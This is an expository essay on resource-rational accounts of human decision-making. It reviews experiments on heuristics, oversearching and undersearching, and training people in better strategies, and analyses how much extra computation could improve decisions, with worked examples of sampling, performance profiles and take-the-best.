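Psychologists already knew the first two. The others were new, although SAT-TTB combines take-the-best with Simon's satisficing. People used all four, and they mostly changed strategy when the program did. For example, they used take-the-best more when one colour dominated and SAT-TTB more when clicks were expensive. But they sometimes chose a gamble without looking at anything, which the program never did. They did this most when the colours were about equally common, and in those cases the program usually used SAT-TTB+.

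On average, people made 3.80 fewer clicks than the program and earned 57.1% as many points. Krueger and colleagues divided the missing points between four causes:

| Cause | Share of the missing points |
|---|---|
| Using the wrong strategy for the situation | 63.0% |
| Clicking as if each click cost more than its stated price | 23.0% |
| Using the right strategy imprecisely | 7.2% |
| Not choosing the best gamble, given the payoffs they had seen | 6.8% |

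More than half of the first share, or 37.2% of all the missing points, came from rounds in which people gambled without looking at anything when they should have looked.

People may have had good reason to accept some of this loss, because moving a mouse and weighing up numbers take effort that the stated price of a click doesn't include. To account for this, the researchers charged the program enough extra per click that it clicked as little as people did. Its score fell by 9%. If the original program's score is 100, the adjusted program scored 91 and people scored 57. Some of the blind gamblers may also have wanted to finish quickly. They were online workers who earned an average bonus of $3.25 for ten minutes, and the researchers didn't measure how much they valued their time. The strategy shortfall in this task is probably smaller than 43%, but the unmeasured effort and time would have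 to matter a great deal to people to explain all of it.

The journal version, *Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2024), likewise concludes that people generally make good use of their limited resources but do not always choose the right strategy for the situation. Its abstract omits the earlier version's claim that people collect too little information. Whether people collect too little depends on how much effort a click really takes.

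### Looking for too long

People who judge moving dots tend to err the other way, by collecting too much evidence. In *Optimality and Some of Its Discontents*, Holmes and Cohen (2014) review two experiments with 80 participants in total. Participants judged moving dots in one experiment, and in the other they judged whether stars filled more than half of the 100 positions on a screen. They earned money for each correct answer and had a few minutes to give as many answers as they could. Looking longer made each answer more reliable but left time for fewer answers.

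The standard model of such judgments treats the evidence as a running total that starts at zero. Evidence for one answer pushes the total up, evidence for the other pushes it down, and noise moves it about at random. The person answers when the total reaches a threshold on either side. A higher threshold means fewer errors and slower decisions. The aim is to maximise

**reward rate = (1 – error rate) / (decision time + all other time in the round)**

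The other time includes seeing the picture, pressing the button and waiting for the next round. For any given difficulty, one threshold gives the highest reward rate. Someone who uses it will have an error rate e and a decision time that satisfy

**decision time / other time = 1 / [1/(e · ln((1 – e)/e)) + 1/(1 – 2e)]**

For instance, a person who gets 10% of answers wrong should spend about 17% as long deciding as on the rest of the round, or about a third of a second if the rest takes two seconds. Researchers can't adjust the formula by assuming a hidden cost of thinking, because looking for another moment costs only the money the person could have earned in that time.

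The 30% of participants who earned the most came close to this formula. Most of the others would have earned more by deciding faster, even though they would have made more errors. But they may not have lost much, since in one typical case that Holmes and Cohen plot, a threshold 25% too high lowers the reward rate by only about 1%. In a later experiment, 17 people practised for at least 13 sessions. By the end they were deciding at about the best speed when the dots were fairly easy to read, but they still took too long over the hardest displays. People could therefore correct at least part of the original shortfall with practice.

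The gamble and dot experiments show no general tendency to think too little or too much. The review *Active information sampling in health and disease* finds the same mixture in other tasks. People have watched a light for longer than was worthwhile before predicting it, but have drawn too few cards before deciding which deck was the most profitable. If the only explanation were that thinking has a drawback researchers had overlooked, people would collect too little information in every task.

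*Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018) describes searches for rare targets, such as tumours in mammograms or weapons in luggage, where accuracy matters far more than speed. Even trained doctors and airport screeners missed too many targets, although they could take as long as they liked. In two studies, researchers first showed people a set of images in which targets were common, and told them when they were right or wrong. Afterwards, people searched for longer and missed fewer targets, so they had already been capable of searching better.

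### Teaching people better strategies

Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, tested directly whether people could use a better strategy than their own. They used a version of the web game with the largest values at the far ends of the routes. Players gained or lost at most 4 points on the first step, at most 8 on the second, and either 24 or 48 on the last. Each click deducted one point.

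The best strategy in such a web again starts with the end circles. A player who finds +48 there should go straight to it without checking the rest of the route. If none holds +48 but one is the clear best, the player should go to that one. If several tie for best, the player should work backwards from them until one route is ahead.

The researchers then built a tutor that commented on how people planned. After every click it calculated

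**loss = value of the best available click – value of the click the person made**

and made the person wait if they had clicked on the wrong circle, while highlighting the right one. Other participants practised without feedback, or received feedback only on where they moved the spider. Everyone then played more webs with no help. A score of 0 is what a random route would earn, and 100 is the best possible strategy's score. The researchers compared people who had trained in different ways and did not test the same people before and after training:

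| Test | Practised without feedback | Trained by the tutor | Share of the gap to 100 that training closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same web | 77.0 | 94.4 | 76% |
| Longer flight-planning task | 57.5 | 74.6 | 40% |
| Flight-planning task a day later | 57.6 | 81.2 | 56% |
| Web with large values anywhere | 59.0 | 77.2 | 44% |
| Planning a cheap road trip | 43.9 | 52.2 | 15% |

For the fourth test, a separate group trained on webs where large values could be anywhere. In the flight and road-trip tests, 100 is the score of a simple strategy that comes close to the best one. Feedback on moves alone helped much less than the tutor in most tests. On the original web it did not help, and people who received it scored 73.5.

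On the original web, the trained group looked at an end circle first in 97.7% of rounds, compared with 66.1% for the people who had practised without feedback. This difference statistically accounted for the trained group's entire advantage, so they did not need to think harder. The untrained group had played the same kind of web and could have adopted the same habit. Their strategy shortfall on the original web was therefore at least 17 points out of 100.

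People found it hard to apply the new strategy to other tasks. In the road-trip task, the trip had to end in a city with an airport, and hotel prices varied most in those cities, so looking at the end first was again a good strategy. Nearly all the tutor's pupils had learned to do this, but they did it on only 46.3% of road trips, compared with 39.4% for people who had practised without feedback. In a further experiment, people kept using the taught strategy in a setting where it was not especially effective, because they had not learned when to use it.

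In one experiment, feedback helped people most when it combined delays with information about which click would have been better. People who had received both scored 87.5, compared with 75.8 for people who had received no feedback. People who had only seen the better click scored 71.8, and people who had only received the delays scored 77.7. Neither group's score differed reliably from that of people who had received no feedback.

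Other researchers have had some success with written instructions. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* describes a program that turns machine-discovered strategies into flowcharts, which improved people's decisions in three kinds of planning problem. In a fourth experiment, the flowcharts helped more than feedback on performance did. *Leveraging AI to improve human planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) extends the approach to problems in which planners cannot observe everything relevant, and describes a tutor that teaches the resulting strategy through increasingly difficult examples.

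### Whether researchers can assume any limit they like

All of these shortfalls would shrink if the brain's limits were tighter than the researchers assume. Holmes and Cohen consider three explanations of this kind for slow decisions about dots:

- People might care about being right as well as about money.
- They might misjudge how much time has passed. Since waiting slightly too long costs less than answering slightly too soon, they would then do well to err on the slow side.
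- They might find it tiring to change their threshold whenever the difficulty changes.

Each of these explanations would make the same behaviour look closer to optimal. The second has the best support. In a separate task, the researchers measured how well the 17 people who practised could judge time, and the worse people were at this, the further they were from the best speed. The third also fits, because after practice people behaved as if they used one threshold for all difficulties, which earned almost as much as adjusting it each time. But no one measured how tiring the adjustment would be.

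*Magnitude-sensitive reaction times reveal non-linear time costs in multi-alternative decision-making* points out that when an animal falls short of an optimal model, biologists must likewise decide whether they have misidentified what the animal is trying to achieve or the behaviour is not well adapted. A researcher who always picks the first explanation will never find that a strategy falls short of the best one.

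Several commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths's 2020 article raised this problem. Ma and Woodford objected that researchers have no principled way of choosing the limits, so different models assume very different ones. Bates, Sims and Jacobs wanted every limit expressed in the same unit, the amount of information a channel can carry. Dimov proposed taking the limits from existing general models of the mind, which already include many experimental findings.

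Lieder and Griffiths agreed that identifying the limits is a bottleneck. They rejected a single unit for all limits, because running out of time is different from running out of memory. They called the freedom to revise assumptions "a double-edged sword". They said researchers who cannot measure a limit separately should judge the model by how well it predicts behaviour it was not built to explain.

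Lieder and Griffiths mainly defend their approach as a modelling method. When another commentator accused them of confusing how the mind works with how it ought to work, they replied that they assume optimality only to generate hypotheses, which they then test. This is a reasonable way to do psychology, but it weakens the claim that people's strategies are near-optimal for their resources. Lieder and Griffiths accept that poor performance could come from a bad strategy, tight limits or both, and that assuming a good strategy lets researchers infer the limits. But researchers who infer the limits this way cannot then use them as evidence that the strategy was good.

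The training experiments largely avoid the problem. If people can learn a strategy in one session and score higher with it, the strategy was within their limits, whatever those limits are.

### Errors in perception

Rahnev and Denison reviewed the evidence that human perception is suboptimal and found eight kinds of task in which people fall short, although many researchers have described perception as close to optimal. When one of two pictures appears more often, for example, people favour it less than they should. They also tend to be overconfident in difficult tasks and underconfident in easy ones. People combine sight and touch almost perfectly when judging a rectangle's height, but in some other tasks a second source of information does not help them at all.

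Averages can hide these failures. Rahnev and Denison reanalysed an experiment in which 17 people judged whether striped patterns tilted clockwise or anticlockwise. Both tilts were equally common, but in 57 of 68 sessions the person significantly favoured one answer. In experiments like this, the group average is usually close to optimal because opposite biases cancel out.

A defender of resource rationality can reply that this is the wrong standard, because Rahnev and Denison's ideal observer receives blurred information from the senses but then calculates perfectly. People can fall short of it while using the best strategy a brain can run. In four experiments reported in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, Yeon and Rahnev (2020) found that when people choose between several options, they lose most of the information from their senses before they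 decide. This loss is part of the budget shortfall if the brain cannot pass on more information, and a strategy shortfall if it can but does not.

*Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* recommends testing separately whether people use the wrong strategy and whether they carry out the right one imprecisely. Krueger and colleagues made a similar division for gambles and found that using the wrong strategy hurt people's performance far more than imprecision did.

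Rahnev and Denison consider general claims that perception is optimal or suboptimal "meaningless", because such claims depend so much on their assumptions. They want researchers to build detailed models of what people do instead.

### Who finds the best heuristic?

Lieder and Griffiths explain that people could have near-optimal heuristics because evolution, development and learning have already found them. Iris van Rooij, Todd Wareham, Patricia Rich and colleagues have argued that this only moves the difficulty from the person to those processes. Finding the best heuristic is in general intractable, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows explosively with the size of the problem. Evolution can also try only a limited number of heuristics, because there are only so many animals and generations.

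The 24 payoffs in the table of gambles can be open or closed in about 17 million combinations, and a complete strategy has to specify what to do in each one, for any payoffs the player might find. Krueger and colleagues therefore used an approximation. A perfect strategy might score higher than theirs, in which case people are even further from the optimum than the 57.1% figure indicates.

Defenders of resource rationality mostly accept that people fall short of the best strategy for their resources. Krueger and colleagues write that perfect resource rationality is "almost certainly" out of reach for people, but they still consider it a useful benchmark. Lieder and Griffiths don't expect people's heuristics to be perfect, because the processes that produce them are limited too. They also agreed with the commentators Haas and Klein that what evolves next depends on what has already evolved,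 which could leave a species with a mediocre solution. And they expect evolution and learning to bring little improvement where mistakes have few consequences, as with most people's beliefs about astronomy.

Even when a problem is intractable in general, a limited search can find a good answer in some cases. But Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij warned in 2011, about a different problem, that settling for an approximate answer does not always make the search manageable. So neither side can establish by argument alone how good people's heuristics are. Researchers have to measure this task by task, and the losses measured so far range from about 1% to more than 40%.

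The experiments also suggest that some of the strategy shortfall comes from a shortage of computation for finding a strategy, rather than for using it. Krueger and colleagues' program made five million simulated decisions to find a strategy for each version of the game, while each participant made 20 real ones. The computer that planned Callaway and colleagues' webs also did far more calculation than any player could, and it found a rule that people could follow with no extra effort.

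## If people choose well on a small budget, does it follow that a larger budget would add little?

Even if new experiments showed that people's strategy shortfall was zero, so that everyone already used the best heuristic their brain could run, an agent with far more computation might still choose much better. People who use the best strategy for their budget stop thinking when going on would take more time and effort than the improvement justifies. A researcher can use that stopping point to estimate what a few more steps would be worth. But people would stop at the same point whether a thousand more steps would add almost nothing or a great deal.

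### Two problems that look alike on a small budget

Suppose that someone works on two problems, and that each step of thinking costs them 10 points' worth of time and effort. This is how good their answer would be after different amounts of thinking (all invented figures):

| Steps of thinking | Value of the answer, flat problem | Value of the answer, steep problem | Cost to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
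| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 95 | 95 | 30 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| 10 | 101 | 120 | 100 |
| 100 | 103 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 103 | 900 | 10,000 |

The third step is worth taking because it adds 15 points and only 10 are deducted for it. The fourth adds only 5, and no later step adds as much as 10. In both problems, the person should stop after three steps, with 95 − 30 = 65 points, so an observer would see the same behaviour and score.

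If both curves level off after 1,000 steps, an agent that could think indefinitely without penalty would get 103 points on the flat problem and 900 on the steep one. The budget shortfall is therefore 38 points on the flat problem and 835 on the steep one, although the strategy shortfall is zero on both.

If a person stops thinking at the best point, there is an upper limit on what more thinking could add, but a very loose one. If each step deducts 10 points and three steps are best, another 997 steps can add at most 9,970 points before the deduction, because otherwise the person should have taken them. The steep curve could rise more than ten times as high as it does in the table without changing the person's best strategy. Similarly, if a sensible person declines to spend a year on a question, a better answer must be worth less to them than a year of their life, but it could still be worth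 far more than the electricity a computer would use to find it.

Researchers can see a little more of the curve by changing the penalty for thinking longer, as they did in the bus experiments. But this reveals only the range of budgets that people will actually use, which in those experiments was seconds.

### A worked case: deciding from a few mental samples

When people guess the total baking time of a cake that has been in the oven for 45 minutes, their answers vary about as much as real baking times do. Each person seems to think of one or a few cakes instead of averaging over everything they know about cakes. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, asked whether deciding this way could be the best use of time when thinking is slow. They call each imagined case a sample and assume that people imagine each possibility in proportion to how likely it is, given what they know.

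One of their examples is a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel on the way to the airport. Suppose the bridge is faster on 70% of mornings like this one. A driver who imagines one morning and picks whichever route is faster in it will take the bridge 70% of the time and the tunnel 30%, and so be right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of mornings. Imagining three mornings and following the majority raises this to 61%. An ideal agent would take the bridge every time and be right on 70% of mornings.

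In general, if p is the chance that the better option is right, and q is the chance that most of the k samples favour it, then

**accuracy = q·p + (1 – q)·(1 – p)**

Vul and colleagues average this over every value of p from 0.5 to 1, treating all values as equally likely. The ideal agent's average accuracy is then 75%. The other 25% is irreducible error, because the driver cannot know this morning's traffic.

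There is a shortcut for averaging the driver's accuracy. If p is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1, and the driver has no idea which route is better, then the bridge's chance of being faster is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In that case, the number of samples that favour the bridge is equally likely to be any number from 0 to k. If x of the k samples favour it, the chance that it really is faster is (x + 1)/(k + 2), which mathematicians call Laplace's rule of succession. With three samples, the majority is equally likely to be two or three. The chance of being right is 3/5 with a majority of two and 4/5 with a majority of three, which averages 70%. The same calculation for any odd k gives

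**average accuracy = 3/4 – 1/(4(k + 2))**

One sample therefore gives 66.7%, three give 70% and five give 71.4%. An even number of samples is never the best choice, because the last one can only produce a tie or confirm the existing majority.

Most of the possible improvement over a coin toss comes from the first sample. But the best number of samples also depends on how long they take. Suppose that each correct decision earns a point, each mistake loses one, and carrying out a decision takes as long as r samples. Then

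**points per unit of time = [(k + 1)/(2(k + 2))] / (1 + k/r)**

where one unit is the time it takes to act. If r is 5, a driver who takes one sample earns 1/3 of a point per decision and spends 1.2 units of time on it, which comes to 0.278 points per unit. Three samples earn 0.4 points but take 1.6 units, which comes to only 0.25. One sample is therefore best, and it remains best until r reaches 9. After that, the best number is the odd number close to √(r – 1) – 1, so an agent should take about ten times as many samples when it can think a hundred times faster.

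This is what happens when the agent thinks faster but acts at the same speed:

| Speed of thinking | Best number of samples | Accuracy | Points in the time of 100 actions | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (r = 5) | 1 | 66.7% | 27.8 | |
| 10 times faster | 7 | 72.2% | 39.0 | 40% |
| 100 times faster | 21 | 73.9% | 45.9 | 65% |
| 1,000 times faster | 69 | 74.6% | 48.6 | 75% |
| Unlimited | No limit | 75.0% | 50.0 | 80% |

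When both agents take the best number of samples for their speed, the agent that thinks 1,000 times faster is right only 8 percentage points more often than the original, but it earns 75% more. A correct answer earns a point and a mistake loses one, so 100 decisions bring in 33 points at the lower accuracy and 49 at the higher one. The faster agent also makes more decisions in the same time. If it still took one sample per decision, as the original does, the time saved would be enough for it to earn 20% more.

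If mistakes earned nothing but carried no penalty, the same increase in speed would raise the payoff by about 33%. Whether the faster agent chooses "much better" therefore depends on the penalty for mistakes, even when the problem and the accuracy are the same.

### The same single sample, with more to gain

Vul and colleagues also simulated choices between 4, 8, 16 and 32 options, with one point for a correct choice and no penalty for a mistake. Taking one sample was still best over a wide range of sampling speeds. But with more options, the best number of samples rose more steeply as sampling got faster, reaching 75 in the range they tested.

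Their assumptions also determine how much an agent with unlimited computation would gain. With N options, if every way of dividing the probability between them is equally likely, one sample gives an accuracy of 2/(N + 1). The ideal agent's accuracy is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)/N. In every row of this table, one sample is the best number for an agent with r = 5:

| Options | Accuracy with one sample | Accuracy with unlimited computation | Increase in points per unit of time |
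|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 75.0% | 35% |
| 4 | 40.0% | 52.1% | 56% |
| 8 | 22.2% | 34.0% | 83% |
| 16 | 11.8% | 21.1% | 116% |
| 32 | 6.1% | 12.7% | 151% |

A person who used their time well would therefore imagine one possibility and go with it in all five cases. If thinking were free and unlimited, their earnings would rise by about a third with two options, but would more than double with 32.

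The ceiling on accuracy also depends on why the person is uncertain. The driver lacks information about the traffic, and no amount of thought will supply it. Now suppose the question is whether a 40-digit number is prime, and the person's hunches are exactly as reliable as the driver's. Taking one sample would again be best at r = 5, and it would again give 66.7% accuracy. But the digits determine the answer, so an agent that could do the arithmetic would be right every time. With a point for each correct answer and a point off for each mistake, that agent would earn 100 points in the time of 100 actions. The person and the driver would each earn 28 in that time, and the driver could never earn more than 50.

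More samples can also add a lot when disasters are rare. Vul and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette, where the gun is harmless five times out of six. Someone who imagines one outcome will usually imagine a harmless one and pull the trigger. Suppose that a gamble wins 1 point 999 times in 1,000 and loses 10,000 points the other time (invented figures). It loses 9 points on average, so it should be refused. An agent that takes one sample accepts it 99.9% of the time, and an agent that takes 70 samples still accepts it 93% of the time. With 5,000 samples, the agent accepts it less than 1% of the time, so most of the benefit comes after the first 70 samples.

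Vul and colleagues suggest that people could avoid this problem by imagining extreme outcomes more often than they occur. A person who does this could refuse the gamble after only a few samples. In that case the main problem is the person's strategy, and a better strategy would bring much of the benefit of a larger budget.

The model's samples may also be more accurate than people's. Vul and colleagues assume that each sample comes from exactly the right distribution, and they expect that producing even one would be slow. If people's samples are less accurate, extra computation could improve each sample as well as provide more of them, and the table of speeds would understate the benefit.

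### How results change with time and speed

The examples so far all depend on how good an agent's answer would be after each amount of thinking. Russell and Subramanian call this a performance profile, which gives the quality of the action a program would take if the deadline arrived at each time t. They illustrate it with three rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce actions of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A program that runs all three in that order has no action ready for the first 2 seconds. The quality of its action is then 0.2 until 7 seconds, 0.5 until 14 seconds, and 0.7 from then on.

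Suppose the deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the first 10 seconds. A program's score is the average height of its profile over those 10 seconds. Running the two-second rule and then the five-second rule scores (5 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.5)/10 = 0.25, and no other program does better. The seven-second rule gives better answers, but it scores only 0.21 by itself because it usually finishes after the deadline.

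On a machine four times faster, the original program would score 0.44. But the seven-second rule would take only 1.75 seconds, and running it alone would score 0.58. Someone who estimated the value of the faster machine by speeding up the original program would therefore miss almost half of the improvement.

They could miss much more than that. Suppose there is also a rule that takes 60 seconds and produces an action of quality 50. The original machine can't finish running it before the deadline, so the best score there is still 0.25. A machine 60 times faster runs it in one second and scores 45. We can't tell from the best program for the original machine whether such a rule exists.

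Finding the best program is usually too hard, so Russell and Subramanian also propose a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, for some fixed number k, it does at least as well on a machine k times faster as any other program can do on the original machine. The comparison uses the worst case and must hold for all environments above some level of complexity. Computer scientists similarly judge sorting methods by how their running time grows with the length of the list, ignoring constant factors.

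Russell and Subramanian show that one program can meet this standard even if its designer doesn't know the deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best ones for 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on. With the three rules above, that means doing nothing at first, then running the two-second rule twice and the seven-second rule once. On a machine four times faster, this sequence has an action of quality 0.2 ready after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds, so it is never behind the best program on the original machine. The factor of four is enough because the earlier runs together take at most as long as the last one, and the last one may suit a deadline only half as long as the real one.

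A psychologist could use this standard to express the shortfall in people's strategies as a difference in speed. If k were 4 for a person's heuristics, a brain four times faster using the same heuristics would do at least as well as the best possible use of the person's present brain. The psychologist would still not know how well the faster brain could do with the best heuristics for its speed. The benefit of a fourfold speedup also varies widely between problems. It may improve results very little where the profile is flat, and it may add only one or two moves of lookahead where the number of possibilities grows exponentially.

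Russell and Subramanian speculate that good designs would stay much the same over a fairly wide range of machine speeds. They exclude machines so small that a slight increase in speed changes the best program, and machines so powerful that they can compute the ideal decision. If they are right, researchers could extrapolate with some confidence from a human brain to a somewhat faster one, but would have much less reason to extrapolate to a machine that can solve the whole problem.

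### Calculating the curve instead of guessing it

In some experiments, researchers know exactly what every choice pays, so they can calculate the curve well beyond the budget that people use. One such approach measures how closely a person's actions depend on the situation. A doctor who gives every patient the same treatment needs to remember very little, while one who tailors the treatment to each patient gets better results but has more to keep in mind. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, call the amount of information about the situation that goes into choosing an action the policy complexity. In bits, it is

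**policy complexity = average of log₂ [chance of the action in this situation / chance of the action overall]**

Suppose a person sees one of four pictures, each equally often, and each picture has its own correct key. Someone who always presses the correct key presses each key a quarter of the time overall, but with certainty when its picture appears, so they use log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Someone who presses keys without looking at the picture uses 0 bits.

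The reward-complexity curve shows the highest average reward possible for each number of bits. On the curve, the chance of pressing a key a when the picture is s is proportional to

**P(a) · exp[β · Q(s, a)]**

Here Q(s, a) is the average reward for pressing the key when that picture is shown, and P(a) is how often the person presses the key overall. With a small β, the person mostly presses their usual keys, and with a large β they press the key with the highest average reward for that picture. Researchers draw the curve by calculating the optimal choices for many values of β and connecting the results. Its slope at each point is 1/β, the extra reward per unit of added complexity.

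Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025), in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, ran an experiment of this kind with 97 people in the final analysis. The correct key paid out 75% of the time, and each of the other three keys paid out 25% of the time. The formulas give this curve:

| Bits used | Highest possible number of rewards in 100 trials |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 |
| 0.5 | 57.3 |
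| 1 | 65.5 |
| 1.5 | 71.3 |
| 2 | 75.0 |

A person who makes the best use of half a bit of memory earns 57 rewards in 100 trials, and more memory could raise this by at most about 31%. Researchers can therefore calculate most of the budget shortfall in this task without observing anyone who uses 2 bits, though they would still have to add the time that a faster agent saves.

In all four of Liu and colleagues' experiments, people were close to the curve. The curve does not determine how many bits a person should use, so the researchers also had to account for the time that more complex choices take. They calculated that people would have earned the most by using more bits than they did. They concluded that complex choices also take mental effort, and that the effort per bit rises as people use more bits. They inferred this effort from the same behaviour, so they cannot rule out that people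 simply used too few bits. Either way, someone can be on the curve and still use far fewer bits than the most it covers.

People don't always stay close to the curve. Gershman and Lai (2021), in *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia*, reanalysed a task in which 36 healthy people and 49 people with schizophrenia learned the correct key for between two and six pictures. Both groups fell below the curve. The gap was generally larger when there were more pictures, and it was smaller for people who used more bits. Extra capacity might therefore bring a person closer to the curve as well as move them along it, which would add more reward than moving along the curve alone. But people who use more bits may also differ in other ways that explain the smaller gap.

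An experimenter can reduce someone's computational budget by limiting their time. When Lai and Gershman gave 200 people one second instead of two to press a key, the people's choices became less complex and they earned less. No one can increase a person's capacity for computation, but researchers can do something similar with programs. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes programs that learned two simple navigation games under different penalties for complexity. Programs with more complex policies earned higher average returns.

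These curves cover only one kind of resource. The calculation assumes that the agent already knows the reward for pressing each key for each picture, so the curve shows how much more reward the agent could get by using that knowledge better. In chess or medicine, much of the difficulty is working out what an action will lead to, and extra computation could help with that too.

The curve also depends on which actions the agent considers. Someone who considers only two of the four keys can earn at most 50 rewards in 100 trials. A researcher who drew the curve for those two keys would see it level off at 50 and might conclude that further thought was useless. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* extends the approach to tasks with many possible actions, where considering only some of them makes the choice easier.

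### More computation allows different strategies

Lieder and Griffiths note that if a brain's limits change enough, researchers may have to work out the best heuristic again. The best procedure for a larger budget may have little in common with the best one for a small budget, so imagining a person doing more of the same can give the wrong answer about what the larger budget would add.

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces much of what is distinctive about human thinking to three limits:

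- **Time.** A person has less than a million hours in which to learn everything they will ever know.
- **Computation.** Each person has one brain, with a fixed capacity.
- **Communication.** People can't copy the contents of one brain into another.

These limits don't have to apply to machines. Engineers can add processors, let a system practise for the equivalent of many lifetimes, and copy what one system has learned to another. Griffiths therefore regards the problems people solve as a small subset of those machines could face, and he expects people and machines to solve problems in different ways.

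His clearest example is the Rubik's cube. The fastest human solvers memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred sequences of turns and work through subgoals, such as completing one side. Their methods fit in a short booklet and take about 50 moves. Mathematicians have used a lot of computation to show that 20 moves are enough from any starting position, but the shortest solutions follow no simple pattern and would fill a huge table.

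A person who applied one of these methods more carefully might save a few moves, and would probably conclude that more thought would add little. The 20-move solution comes from searching for the whole route at once, which no person can do. This extra computation saves at least 60% of the moves, but that matters only to someone who wants a short solution, because both approaches solve the cube every time.

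Griffiths makes the same point about subgoals in general. People break a long problem into parts because they can't plan all the way to the end. An agent with enough computation wouldn't need to. Experts at the board game Go have called some AI systems' moves alien because they couldn't tell what the moves were for. The systems had chosen them because they gave a small expected advantage many moves later. A player who thinks in familiar subgoals could spend much longer on the position and still never consider such a move.

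Some of the advantages that Griffiths describes involve information as well as computation. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players, had practised for many human lifetimes. Practice games can be generated from the rules of Go alone, so this experience required only computation, and the resulting advantage counts as part of the budget shortfall. A system that has read millions of medical records also has more experience than any doctor, but that experience includes information the doctor lacks, which more processing power in the doctor's brain would not supply.

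Griffiths argues that people get around the limit on communication with teaching, writing and institutions such as scientific journals, which let them build on what others have worked out. Someone who learns to solve the cube from a booklet doesn't have to discover the sequences of turns. Some of the heuristics that people use on a small budget therefore came from a much larger one, shared among many people over a long time. Extra computation may add less on problems that people have studied for generations.

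### The problems people meet and study

Researchers can measure how close people come to the best strategy only if they can at least approximate that strategy. They therefore choose small problems, which often leave little room for improvement. In the web game, for example, even a player who chose every click perfectly would have gained little from seeing the whole web. No one could run the same test on choosing a research project or a country's energy policy, where an agent with more computation might have much more to gain.

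The tasks are also short. Vul and colleagues estimate that a trial in a typical experiment lasts a few seconds and that considering one possibility, or taking one sample, takes a few tenths of a second, so the ratio r is about 10. At that ratio, someone who loses as much from a mistake as they gain from a correct answer should take one or three samples. A participant who earns a few cents per answer has no reason to think for an hour, even if doing so would improve the answer.

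People think more when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues compared 25 earlier studies in which people repeatedly guessed which of two options would pay off, and estimated how many samples people used in each. The estimates rose with the amount of money better guesses would earn (correlation 0.61). But even the highest stakes in these studies were small.

In everyday life, people may select problems in a similar way. Vul and colleagues compare choosing a number, such as how long to wait for a late friend, to throwing a ball of paper into a bin. If the bin is an inch below your hand, you don't need to aim. If it is on the street and you are at the top of the Empire State Building, aiming won't help. Careful aim makes a difference only at distances in between, such as across a room. People can often choose which problems to work on. They tend to take up work, games and projects in which the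 amount of thought they can give makes a difference, and to leave alone problems that would need a million hours of it. A moderate amount of thought will often bring most of the available benefit on the problems they take up, partly because they have avoided those that need far more.

The selection of tasks can also make people look worse than they are. Lieder and Griffiths point out that several apparent biases make sense once researchers account for the differences between laboratory tasks and the environments that suit people's strategies. So a person may do badly at an unfamiliar game and still choose well in ordinary life.

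If a little thought is enough for most of the decisions people already make, extra computation would add little for an agent that only had to make those decisions. But an agent with a much larger budget could also take on problems that people leave alone, and records of people's choices contain very little evidence about how well it would do on those.

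## When does a simple rule do as well as a method that computes more?

Nobody can tell from people's choices alone how much a larger computation budget would add. But for prediction from cues, a common kind of problem, researchers can test this directly. They run a simple rule and a method that computes much more on the same data, and count which is right more often. Cues are facts that point towards an answer without settling it. A doctor predicts from symptoms, for example, and a judge from a defendant's record.

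### Deciding on one good reason

In the experiment on gambles, people who used take-the-best looked only at the payoffs for the most likely colour. Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed the heuristic in 1996 for comparisons, such as which of two cities has more people. The person checks the cues from most to least reliable, stops at the first one that separates the two options, and picks the option it favours. A cue's reliability, or validity, is the share of comparisons it gets right among those where it separates the options.

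Suppose someone knows four things about two towns (all invented figures):

| Cue | Right when it separates two towns | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional capital | 90% | No | No |
| Top-division football team | 85% | Yes | No |
| University | 75% | No | Yes |
| Intercity station | 70% | No | Yes |

Neither town is a capital, so take-the-best uses the next cue, the football team, picks A and stops. Tallying, which counts the cues favoring each town, picks B by two to one.

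A weighted sum counts every cue according to its reliability. The football team favours A by 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1, while the university favours B by 3 to 1 and the station favours B by 2.3 to 1. If the cues' errors are independent, we can multiply the odds for B, which gives 7 to 1. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, which are the weights in the sum. Combining all three cues gives B a 55% chance of being larger.

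But most university towns probably also have an intercity station. If the station added nothing to what the university already indicated, the odds on B's side would be only 3 to 1, and A would be the better bet at 65%. A method therefore needs examples to learn how much the cues overlap before it can weigh them properly. Take-the-best ignores the overlap. It also loses nothing by stopping early if each cue's weight is larger than all the later weights combined, as with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, because the later cues could never outweigh the first one that separates the options.

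### The contests

*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) describes a 1999 contest in which Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best and tallying with multiple regression, which finds the weights that best fit the known examples and takes overlap into account. The contest used 20 data sets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Each method learned from half of the data and predicted the other half.

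Take-the-best did better than regression, although it looked up only 2.4 cues per comparison on average, against 7.7 for the other two methods. When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

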